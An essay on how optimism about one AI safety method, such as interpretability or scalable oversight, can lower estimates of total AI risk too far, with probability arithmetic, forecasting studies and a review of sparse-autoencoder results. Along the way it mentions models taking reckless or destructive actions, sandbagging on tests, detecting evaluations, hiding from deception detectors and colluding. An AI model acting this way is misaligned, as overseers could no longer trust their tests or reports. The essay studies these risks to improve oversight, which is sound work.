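# How optimism about one AI safety method can lower estimates of overall AI risk

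## Judging a method and judging the danger are different tasks

AI safety researchers study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. They pursue fairly separate lines of work, each meant to produce a technique, such as a way to read what is going on inside a model. A *method* is one of these lines of work together with the technique it is meant to produce. A method's *proponent* is a researcher who works on it and expects it to succeed.

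Proponents also have views about how dangerous AI is, and colleagues preparing a release, journalists, and legislators want to hear those views. A *total risk estimate* is a judgment of how likely an AI system, or AI development as a whole, is to cause catastrophe by any route. Someone who has spent five years on a technique and thinks it is going well may arrive at a lower estimate than the evidence supports. If that estimate influences whether a company releases a model or what it tells the public, other people bear the consequences of that optimism.

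Much of the debate concerns two methods. One is *interpretability*, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Developers can look at every one of the billions of numbers that make up a large language model, but the numbers carry no labels. Interpretability researchers search for patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, then suppress or amplify a pattern and watch how the output changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a typical use. Anthropic had seen the model occasionally take reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and its researchers concluded from the internal activity that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them. They also looked for signs that the model recognised it was being tested without saying so in its written reasoning.

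*Scalable oversight* techniques are meant to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably check unaided. In one technique, two copies of a model argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In another, a model writes criticisms of a long piece of code for a person to read. Such techniques become more necessary as AI does more of the work. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, anticipates AI systems that do much of the research behind risk assessments and may also be able to manipulate the evidence.

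### What a developer decides, and what it writes down

A developer decides whether to release a model, who gets access, and which safeguards come with it. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 cover most of the range. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's large jump in capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. In June it released one model in two forms. Fable 5 went to everyone, with added classifiers (programs that detect requests on risky subjects such as biology and hacking, and block them or pass them to another model). Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes much the same arrangement for the November models, with an application process for organisations that want the less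 restricted form.

A developer can also decide not to release a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers a system that appeared more powerful than the Mythos models and that Anthropic did not intend to release. Withholding a model does not remove the danger, because staff may still use it for the company's own research. Anthropic's policy therefore extends its risk reporting to some internal models, including any that do fully autonomous research on a large scale.

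A *safety claim* is a statement by a developer or researcher that a system's risk is acceptable or low. Developers make most of their detailed safety claims in a few kinds of document. A *system card* accompanies a new model and describes its test results, its safeguards and the developer's safety assessment. In a *risk report*, a developer considers its models together and argues how much catastrophic risk they pose. Anthropic's policy requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must give the risk remaining after safeguards for each kind of threat, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

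A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and describes it as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until they decommission the system. Because the argument covers only the stated use, a case for giving a model to forty vetted security teams does not justify giving it to the public.

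These documents also show how small a part any one method plays in the argument. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the discussion of misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour, and unknown to the company, is very unlikely. That claim has four supporting claims, one of which relies on the company's alignment assessment. Interpretability findings are only part of the evidence in such assessments. Another of the eight is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning roughly that nobody has overlooked an important way for things to go wrong. Major progress in interpretability would do little to support that claim or to stop people from seeking a model's help with biological weapons, a threat that Anthropic assesses separately.

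### Three questions

It helps to separate three questions that are often asked together: whether a method is worth working on, whether it will work, and whether a particular system is safe enough to release.

Suppose Ana, a researcher, is building a detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags deception. She gives it a one in five chance of becoming reliable. She is still quite sure the work deserves her next several years, because few people are working on the problem, a reliable detector would be enormously valuable, and the field would learn something even from a failed attempt. Then her employer finishes a new model and asks her whether it is safe to release. She says no, because the detector currently catches 60 out of 100 lies that her team planted in test models, and nobody knows how it would do on lies that nobody planted. The detector also has no bearing on whether a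 user could get the model's help making a weapon.

Ana's answers are consistent. Whether a method is worth pursuing depends on what else she could do with her time, and one that is unlikely to work can still be an excellent choice if the potential benefit is large enough. Philosophers of science make a similar distinction between pursuing a theory and accepting it. The release decision concerns one particular system, with the safeguards that exist today, and every way it could do serious harm. If Ana is wrong about her research, she loses some years, but a wrong release harms people who had no say in it.

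The answers can also differ in the other direction. A colleague who thinks Ana's detector is a dead end might readily approve the release of a small model that is too weak to do much damage.

"Will it work?" is probably the most ambiguous of the questions, because "work" can mean so many things. A detector may beat earlier detectors on a standard test, be useful as one alarm among several, or be reliable enough that a developer could release a model based on a clean result. A researcher who has good evidence for a modest claim can start assuming a more ambitious one without noticing, because "it works" can express either.

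### Spillover

*Spillover* is an unwarranted drop in someone's estimate of total risk, caused by confidence in one method. The method's proponents may lower their own estimates, or people who trust them may lower theirs. This matters when the lower estimate shapes a release decision or a public assurance. But a confident researcher may still think the danger is high, and a low estimate may never reach anyone with the power to act on it.

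The most important word in the definition is "unwarranted". Suppose Ana puts the chance of catastrophe from a future model at 10%, half of it from deception by the model and half from misuse by people. After a year of very good results with her detector, she lowers her estimate to 2%. Even a perfect detector would remove only the deception risk, which would leave her estimate at 5%. Some of the drop is therefore unwarranted, because her optimism about the detector has also lowered her estimate of the risk from misuse, which the detector cannot detect.

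Real estimates rarely separate their parts like this, which makes spillover hard to spot and probably easier to commit. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like", and published a separate report on sabotage risk to avoid relying on those assessments alone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, says more bluntly that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes". Mowshowitz adds that most of the resulting decisions are good, and tentatively agrees with the current rating of misalignment risk. Both sources show that the ratings depend partly on judgment, which a proponent's confidence in a method could influence, though neither shows that such enthusiasm has changed a rating.

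The ratings are also coarse. In its June system card, Anthropic called alignment risk "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body. This may just be loose drafting. But if both phrases can stand for the same judgment, an outsider could not detect a modest drop in estimated risk caused by someone's optimism.

### What spillover is easy to confuse with

A lower estimate is sometimes correct. If a method removes a real danger, keeping the old estimate is a mistake, and accusing every optimist of bias would mean ignoring evidence. One test for bias is whether someone with the same evidence but no stake in the method would have lowered the estimate by as much. This is hard to check because the people who know the evidence best are often the people who produced it.

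Justified updates to a risk estimate should go up as well as down, and at least one recent update went up. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", where the company had earlier said "very low". Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. In the same document, it reports that the new model did better than Mythos 5 on its automated audit of misaligned behaviour. The company therefore gave a worse overall rating despite a better audit result, as one would hope if it judges the two separately, though a single case cannot establish that it always does.

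Spillover differs from deliberate deception because the speaker believes the low estimate. An executive who privately believes that a model is dangerous but tells the public it is safe is lying. A common way to catch a liar is to compare private messages with public statements, but this would not detect spillover because the two would match.

Commercial and competitive pressure can lead to the same release even when no one is optimistic. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of the policy drops that unconditional commitment. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy therefore leaves room for *marginal risk analysis*, the argument that a developer's own systems add relatively little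 to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the company's risk reports let it signal that it considers the industry-wide risk unacceptably high even if it decides to proceed.

Whether or not that reasoning is sound, it does not depend on anyone's confidence in interpretability. The company releases the model even though the estimate of total risk stays high, so correcting researchers' overconfidence would not change the decision. Mixed cases surely exist, since a company that is eager to release has reason to welcome a hopeful researcher. In those cases, the useful question is whether a higher risk estimate would have changed the decision.

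### The worry within the field

People who work on AI safety have raised this concern. In May 2025 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda argued that interpretability was unlikely to become a highly reliable safeguard by itself. One reader, who had experience in neuroscience research, replied with a worry about researchers who are overconfident that their methods "catch everything" and who then make decisions on that basis. The reader suggested serious work on the limits of the methods and showing the results to whoever decides about deployment. The reader reported no actual case, but the worry covers most of the chain, from confidence in a method to a false sense of coverage to a decision.

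The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch had approached the subject from psychology some years earlier. In 2018 Critch drafted a list of biases likely to impair judgments of AI risk, choosing effects that had held up well when other psychologists repeated the experiments. A prospective co-author wanted the passage out of the paper, on the grounds that academic AI researchers would not know the field of cognitive science, and Critch published it only years later. The list has five entries:

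- Illusion of control: people expect to succeed at something more often than the objective odds justify.
- Scope insensitivity: intuitive judgments barely respond when the stakes grow by orders of magnitude.
- Escalation of commitment, or the sunk cost fallacy: people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. Software teams seem especially prone to it.
- The mere-exposure effect: people come to like what they encounter repeatedly.
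- Optimism bias: people think that they are less at risk than their peers from things like cancer, divorce or car accidents.

Critch had in mind developers who misjudge the system they have built, which differs slightly from a proponent misjudging how a method affects the total danger. Some entries on the list apply better than others. Illusion of control and escalation of commitment closely fit a researcher who has invested years in a technique. Scope insensitivity fits less well because, as Critch acknowledged, it can raise an estimate of risk as easily as lower it. A reader objected that the list left out the most important candidate, motivated reasoning, which is the habit of reaching the conclusion one would like to be true. The reader thought its effects were largest where the right answer is hard to evaluate. The chance of an AI catastrophe is very hard to evaluate. But the research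 behind the list covered topics such as personal health risks, the value people place on public goods, and software projects, so applying it to AI researchers and their methods is an inference.

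## From confidence in one method to a low estimate of total risk

Even without any of the biases on Critch's list, researchers can lower their risk estimates too far by mishandling probabilities, as careful, honest people sometimes do. Five such mistakes tend to follow one another, starting when a researcher decides what to work on. Simple arithmetic can illustrate each one, and the percentages are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

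### People join the method they rate highest

Imagine five methods, each with a true 30% chance of success, which nobody knows. A thousand researchers each estimate the chances of all five, and their errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The researchers are not biased towards optimism, and about half of all their estimates are too low. Each researcher then goes to work on the method they rated highest.

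About 200 people work on each method, and on average they rate their own method at nearly 42%. The extra 12 points come entirely from researchers choosing the method they rate highest. The highest of five independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so researchers in all five groups have usually overestimated their favourite method. Averaging the views of a method's 200 proponents does not correct this, because each of them chose the method for their high rating of it.

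The researchers who chose other methods err in the opposite direction, but by less, giving a method they passed over about 27% on average. A critic who works on a rival method is therefore also slightly biased, and only a poll of all thousand researchers would average 30%.

James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study business decisions, called this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. A manager who always picks the project with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if the estimates are unbiased. The average disappointment grows with the number of projects to choose from. With 30 equally good projects, the top estimate is about two standard deviations too high, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

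The bias is smaller when the options really differ in quality. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) reran their simulation of three options after a reader led them to an error. The top estimate was too high by 0.85 standard deviations when the options were equally good, by 0.54 when each was one standard deviation better than the next, and by 0.21 when the gap was two. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for the one-deviation gap, so the bias shrinks more slowly than they first thought as the options move further apart.

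People also choose a method because of a supervisor, a skill they already have, or a job that happened to be open. If these reasons matter as much as the rating and are unrelated to it, the inflation in the five-method example falls from 12 points to about 8. It probably rises again over time, because people who lose faith in a method are the most likely to leave.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat the estimate as uncertain and combine it with a *prior*, meaning an estimate of how options of this sort usually turn out. If both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the correction is:

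revised estimate = prior + w × (rating − prior)

Here w is the variance of the true values divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the errors (variance is the standard deviation squared). Suppose safety methods have a 20% chance of working on average, and their true chances vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. A proponent of one method estimates 40%. If proponents' errors also have a standard deviation of 10 points, w is one half and the revised estimate is 30%. If the errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, w is one fifth and the revised estimate is 24%.

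A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that it is not obvious which prior to use. This is a serious difficulty in AI safety, where hardly any method has yet succeeded or failed at the task people most want it for. The formula still shows which way to adjust and what the adjustment depends on.

### Forecasts by researchers about their own work

Clinical trials can show how optimistic researchers are about their own projects, because most trials eventually have a clear result. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Benjamin, Hey and colleagues searched a public registry every month from September 2013 to April 2017 for trials that had not yet begun recruiting patients. Within about six and a half months of each trial's registration, they emailed its lead investigator and asked for the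 probability that the trial would find a statistically significant result in favour of the treatment, reach full recruitment, and close by the planned date. Of 4,443 investigators, 740 replied, and the team then waited for the trials' outcomes.

| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Average forecast | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result in favour of the treatment | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% |
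| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% |
| Closure on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% |

The investigators were too optimistic about all three, least so about the science and extremely so about the schedule. Their forecasts of the main result were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. Someone who knew only how often trials in general finish on time would have predicted closing dates far better than the people running the trials. Schedules matter in AI safety too, because a detector that becomes reliable two years after the release of the model it was meant for does nothing to make that release safer.

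The study has weaknesses. Five in six investigators did not reply, those who did had no reward for accuracy, and some may have given a confident number because they thought trial leaders should sound confident. Its results also cannot distinguish the effect of selection from wishful thinking. Benjamin and colleagues cite a study of neurologists in which co-investigators were no more hopeful about a treatment than independent experts, so involvement in a project does not always inflate expectations.

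Machine-learning researchers similarly overestimate their own papers' chances of acceptance. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed people who had submitted work to NeurIPS 2021, one of the field's main conferences. The survey reminded them that the conference had accepted about 21% of submissions over the previous four years. Respondents' median forecast for their own papers was 70%, and the conference accepted 25.8%. More than one response in twenty gave a 100% chance. Reviewers often disagree, so nobody could have predicted individual decisions very well, but a forecaster who took that into account would have stayed close to the base rate.

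Neither a trial nor a conference decision is much like controlling a dangerous AI system. But I think it is fair to assume that the direction of the error carries over, and perhaps also its rough size for scientific success, which was about 16 points in the medical case.

### Reading a clean test as safety

Suppose Ana's team finishes the deception detector and runs it on a new model, and the detector flags nothing. How much safer the model looks depends on the detector's *sensitivity*, the share of real problems a test detects.

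Take 1,000 models, of which 100 have a hidden problem, so that the chance before testing is 10%. Assume the test never raises a false alarm. If its sensitivity is 95%, it catches 95 of the 100 and misses 5. Then 905 models pass, 5 of them with the problem, and the chance that a model with a clean result has the problem is 0.6%. If its sensitivity is 50%, it misses 50, and 950 models pass. The chance is then 5.3%, or roughly half of what it was before anyone ran the test. With p for the chance before testing and s for sensitivity:

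chance of a problem after a clean test = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Ana's detector caught 60 of the 100 lies that her team had planted. At that rate, the risk remaining after a clean result is 4.3%. If the detector catches only 20% of the lies that nobody planted, the remaining risk is 8.2%, not much lower than the 10% risk without testing. False alarms matter much less. If the test with a 95% detection rate also wrongly flagged one sound model in ten, the remaining risk would rise only from 0.55% to 0.61%.

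Nobody knows the detector's sensitivity exactly, and a small doubt about it can raise the remaining risk more than one might expect. Suppose Ana is 90% sure that the sensitivity is 95%, but allows a 10% chance that a deceptive model has learned to hide from the detector, which would then catch nothing. Her average sensitivity is 85.5%, and the remaining risk is 1.6%. If she had ignored the possibility of hiding, as a proponent of the detector is probably most tempted to do, she would have reported 0.6%, nearly three times less.

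#### Many tests that amount to a few

Several clean tests are better than one if they would miss different problems. Eleven clean, independent tests, each with a sensitivity of 50%, would lower a 10% risk to about 1 in 18,000. But if nine of the eleven look for the same thing and would all miss the same problems, the developer effectively has only three tests, and the risk is 1.4%.

Those counts come from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines a Google DeepMind argument that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, meaning secretly working against its developers. Part of the argument relied on 11 tests of situational awareness, which is roughly a model's understanding of its own circumstances. The reviewers found that nine of them tested the same ability, whether the model can notice that it must change a configuration file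 to finish a task. They also objected that the safety case gave no reason to rule out *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A model with some strategic awareness would have both the means and a motive to do this, so the tests may be least sensitive to the models that are most important to detect. The calculation uses invented sensitivities, so it does not show how much risk remained in DeepMind's case.

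#### Rare harms

A clean result is also weak evidence when the harm is rare. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), of the security company APIsec's research arm, calculates how much such a result should shift belief between two possible rates of harmful answers, such as 1 in 1,000 prompts and 1 in 2,000. If a run of 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, produces no harmful answers, the odds of the higher rate fall only to 0.77 times their earlier value, which lowers a 10% probability to 7.9%.

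With harm rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same 520 clean answers cut the odds that the model is the more dangerous of the two about fourteenfold, so a 10% suspicion falls to 0.8%. Such tests can therefore be quite good evidence about common harms, even though they are nearly worthless for rare and catastrophic ones. Kaur calculates that for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean prompts would not halve those odds.

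A better test can get around this. Suppose a team of attackers can extract harmful output from 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by that team is then as much evidence that a model is acceptable as about 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 example. If the team instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, a failed attempt is very weak evidence. A proponent who advertises a high success rate against dangerous models therefore also needs to give the success rate against acceptable ones.

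#### Problems nobody has thought of

All of this concerns problems that somebody knew to look for. A team that has fixed every failure it found in testing may feel that the model has none left, but the remaining danger comes from failures the team has not yet seen.

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not yet recorded. In the simplest version of their method, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, they divide the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of animals caught. Applied to AI, if 12 kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 1,000 test sessions, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 1.2%.

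*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends this to a developer who keeps testing and wants to know when to stop. The procedure gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than those from simpler versions of the old method. But the guarantee holds only if test sessions are like real use, or differ from it in a known way, and only if someone can recognise a failure when it happens. A model that behaves well because it has detected the test would break the first condition, and successful deception would break the second. The limit also covers only how often new failures appear, not how bad they are, so one new failure in 10,000 sessions could be a deleted folder or something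 much worse.

### Adding up the proponents' estimates

Someone who doubts every individual method may still find their number reassuring. If five proponents each give their own method a 40% chance of working, and the methods succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one works is about 92%. If the true chance is 10% for each method, the chance that at least one works falls to about 41%.

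So the total depends heavily on whether the individual ratings are right. In the earlier example of a thousand researchers, proponents put a method's chance of success at 42% on average, when the true chance was 30%. If five methods are each overrated by that much, the estimated chance that all of them fail drops from 17% to 7%.

The proponents also need to mean the same thing by "works", and the calculation only applies to total failure if any one of the methods would be enough by itself. Suppose each method has a 40% chance of being useful, and a useful method has a one in four chance of being enough by itself. Each method then has a 10% chance of being enough, and the chance that at least one of the five is enough is 41%, even if all five proponents were right about the 40%.

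The other weak point is the assumption that the methods succeed or fail independently. There might, for example, be an even chance that advanced models learn to mislead any check their developers devise, which would defeat all five methods. For each method to keep its 40% chance overall, it must have an 80% chance of working if this obstacle is absent and no chance if it is present. At least one method is then nearly certain to work if the obstacle is absent, so the overall chance that at least one works is 50%, down from 92%, even though each method's rating is unchanged. With methods rated at 10%, the same obstacle lowers the chance that at least one works from 41% to 34%.

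Dung and Mai (2025) give a starker example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail in one case in 10 billion. If they always fail under the same conditions, all ten will fail in 10% of cases, so they protect no better than one safeguard would.

To see where real methods fall between those extremes, Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend early in training to share human aims, and collusion between AI systems. Dung and Mai found that three of the cheapest techniques share almost all their weaknesses. The first trains a model on human ratings of its answers, the second trains it on an AI's ratings, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.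 All three fit into the usual way of training language models and assume that judging an answer is easier than producing it.

Together, the two methods introduced earlier would cover nearly everything on the list. Debate between two models, a form of scalable oversight, might expose a model that only pretends to share human aims. Such a model might fool representation engineering, an interpretability technique that finds and alters patterns inside the model, but this technique should hold up against several conditions that threaten debate. Both methods could still fail if a model behaves well in training and then applies what it learned badly in new situations.

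Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they filled in the comparison more by argument than by experiment. The analysis gives good reason to think that 92% is too high for a set of similar methods, but no one yet knows by how much.

### Forgetting an assumption

A proponent may say that her method has a 60% chance of success if alignment is *tractable*, meaning that people can get AI systems to pursue intended aims with roughly the tools now in view. She thinks there is a 30% chance that alignment is tractable. If the method cannot succeed otherwise, its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. If it would have a 10% chance even when alignment is not tractable, the total rises to 25%, still well below 60%.

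A researcher can easily forget that her project's 60% chance of success assumes the problem is tractable, because forgetting this doesn't affect which project she should choose. Suppose the problem has a 30% chance of being tractable, and a rival project has a 40% chance of success if it is. Neither project can succeed otherwise, so their overall chances are 18% and 12%, and hers is still the better choice. She can spend years considering only the tractable case without choosing worse projects. But when a colleague asks how worried to be about the next model, she remembers 60% instead of 18%.

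Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that humanity is likely to fail at alignment, warned about this habit in 2022. He described people who reason that if their scheme cannot work, everyone is doomed anyway, so they may as well assume that it can. He replied that people who accept one convenient assumption on these grounds go on to accept others, usually without keeping count, and soon end up planning for a world that is very unlikely to be the real one. For example, if four assumptions each have a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones hold, there is only a 24% chance that all four are true. A method that has a 60% chance of working if all four are true, and no chance otherwise, has about a 14% chance overall.

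One can accept the warning and still pursue hopeful plans. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, grants for the sake of argument that the odds are very poor but calls the frame of mind he recommends demotivating. In card games, an "out" is a card that would let a losing player win. Playing for an out is sensible if the player remembers how few are left in the deck, but a player who bets everything because one exists makes the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

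Yudkowsky would discount proponents' hopes much further than these calculations do. In a field this hard, Yudkowsky wrote, a scheme that seems on first analysis to have a 40% chance of working has none in practice, and even one that seems certain to an expert might have a 50% chance. On that view, five methods rated at 40% each would together have no chance of working. Yudkowsky bases this on comparisons with rocket prototypes and computer security, where first attempts usually fail in ways the designers did not foresee. The comparisons are reasonable, but they do not establish a discount that large. The trial investigators' forecasts averaged about 60%, and 43% of the trials succeeded. That gap implies a much smaller discount, though drug developers have had far more practice than anyone has had with advanced AI.

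### Dangers the method would leave in place

Even a perfect version of Ana's detector would not reduce the risk from misuse, because a model that faithfully follows instructions can follow a criminal's. Anyone estimating total risk has to list the routes to catastrophe separately before judging how much a method reduces it.

Suppose the total risk is 20%, with 10 percentage points from AI systems pursuing unintended aims and 10 from misuse and everything else. (Adding the routes ignores the small chance that more than one occurs.) A hopeful manager hears that there is a 92% chance that at least one of five methods will work, multiplies the whole 20% by the remaining 8%, and gets 1.6%.

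But the methods address only the first 10 percentage points. Correcting that alone raises the estimate to 10.8%. If a common obstacle also reduces the chance of success from 92% to 50%, the estimate becomes 15%. A method that works may still go unused because it is expensive or makes the product worse, which Dung and Mai call a safety tax. They give the example of building only AI systems as weak as those of 2010. This would be perfectly safe, but nobody would agree to it. If developers would use a successful method 80% of the time, the final estimate is 16%, ten times what the manager thought.

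More than half of that difference comes from the first correction. To make it, the manager needed no statistics and only had to ask which dangers the methods were meant to address.

### What proponents know that others do not

A method's proponents have seen it fail in ways that no paper describes, and they know which of the critics' objections they have already dealt with. Someone who discounts everything they say because they are enthusiastic ignores some of the best evidence available.

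The forecasting studies partly support them. The trial investigators' forecasts were too high but still informative. When one trial succeeded and another did not, the investigator on the successful trial had given the higher forecast about three times out of four. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (2024) reports a similar result for machine learning. Authors at another large conference ranked their own submissions, and their rankings improved estimates of the scores that reviewers would give. People can therefore be good at ranking their own work even when they overrate all of it.

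Their doubts seem especially worth hearing. In the NeurIPS survey, Rastogi and colleagues found that forecasts up to about 35% matched the actual acceptance rate quite well, while forecasts above 35% had no relation to it. Trial investigators who were very pessimistic about recruitment or timing also forecast better than their more moderate colleagues, and very confident ones forecast worse. If Ana says her detector has serious problems, her employer should probably believe her.

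Ana's confidence can count most in interpreting a clean test, because a proponent may have direct evidence of the test's sensitivity. If she can show that her detector catches 95% of problems like the ones that matter, where outsiders had assumed 50%, the remaining risk falls from 5.3% to 0.6%. She would need to show this on problems that her team did not design, and on models with a reason to hide them. Without such results, the estimate should stay near 5%, however confident she is.

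Expertise reduces the discount for the selection effect but does not remove it. In the earlier example, a rating of 40% shrank to 30% because proponents' errors were as large as the real differences between methods. If long experience cuts those errors in half, the rating shrinks only to 36%. Nobody has measured how large proponents' errors are in AI safety, so a reader cannot tell which discount applies.

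Progress on a method is also some evidence that alignment is tractable. If an encouraging result was twice as likely if alignment is tractable as if it isn't, the chance of tractability rises from 30% to 46%, and the overall chance of success from 18% to 28%. The overall chance would rise a little more if the result also raised the 60%. This is a substantial increase, but 28% is still less than half of the proponent's original estimate.

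Knowing one method well helps least with estimating the combined effect of several. If five proponents are each right that their method has a 40% chance of working, the chance that at least one works could still be anywhere from 40%, if the methods all succeed or fail together, to 92%, if they are independent. It could be even higher if some methods tend to succeed where others fail. To narrow that range, someone has to study how the methods fail as a group, which is no single proponent's job. Ana's knowledge about deception also doesn't apply to the 10 points of risk from misuse and other causes, which stay at 10 however well her detector works.

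## What was expected of interpretability and scalable oversight, and what was found

Nobody has tracked AI safety researchers' forecasts the way Benjamin and colleagues tracked those of trial investigators. The nearest substitute is to compare leading proponents' published forecasts with what happened later. There are only a handful of these forecasts, and several have no agreed test that would settle them, so they cannot be used to calculate an average error in percentage points. The comparison still shows which hopes failed, how long that took, and who discovered the failures.

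### An MRI for AI

The best-known forecasts about interpretability come from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in April 2025. Amodei wrote that recent breakthroughs had convinced him the field was on the right track towards something like a very precise MRI scanner for AI models. Developers would scan a finished model for a tendency to lie or seek power, treat whatever they found with further training, and scan again to check whether that had worked.

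He said he would "bet strongly" that, on its current trajectory, interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Amodei's evidence was real but fell far short of a scanner. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, in a medium-sized commercial model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, so they had found perhaps 3%. They could also trace some short chains of reasoning. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and asked several other teams to find it. Multiple teams succeeded,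 some with help from interpretability tools. But those teams knew the model had a flaw, and nobody knows in advance whether a new model has one.

Amodei expected the method to help with misuse as well. If developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and map what dangerous knowledge it holds. Such a tool would reduce the risk from misuse too, unlike Ana's detector, but it did not yet exist when Amodei described it.

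### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler rival

Researchers found those 30 million features with *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few patterns from a very large set. They turned to this method because the model's own units, its *neurons*, seemed hopeless to interpret one at a time. A single neuron might respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them.

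In March 2025, a month before Amodei's essay, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind published disappointing results from a test of these tools. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose to test sparse autoencoders on detecting when a user wants help with something harmful, because they expected them to have an advantage at this task. They trained their detectors on about 4,000 prompts, then tested them on 3,850 others that included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful.

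The competing detector was a *linear probe*, a very simple detector that adds up the model's internal activity using weights learned from labelled examples and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used only one of the autoencoder's patterns could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 patterns, it fitted them and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

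The team had predicted the opposite, reasoning that a detector built from a few clean concepts would be less likely to rely on accidental quirks of the training data. The autoencoders did help them find and remove such quirks, which may have made the probe look slightly better than it otherwise would have. Smith and colleagues concluded that sparse autoencoders were still worth keeping as a tool but were unlikely to bring a major advance, and that the field had probably over-invested in them. The team moved most of its effort to other work.

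Other researchers had reached much the same result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on tasks where the method had at first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality data, and got similar results with simpler tools. In their informal account, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they report that promising results misled them several times, and that each time the advantage disappeared once they had tried hard to find a strong alternative to compare against. They found this discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win".

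That is probably the most direct evidence of inflated confidence in either field, though nobody involved was careless or dishonest. A researcher who tries a favourite tool on a task and sees it work has learned that the tool can do the task. Finding out whether it does better than a simpler alternative takes a second experiment, which the tool's proponents have little incentive to run.

An explanation can also look convincing when there is nothing to explain. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "brain activity" that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the standard analysis did not correct for the many comparisons it made. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Several of its main techniques, including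 sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and have learned nothing. A sensible remedy is to run the technique on a random network too, and count only what it finds in the trained network but not in the random one.

### Why a clean scan would prove little

In May 2025, Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, made the more general case against relying on interpretability. He criticized an argument that he said he used to believe. According to that argument, developers must look inside an AI to know whether it is aligned, because a deceptive AI can say whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder.

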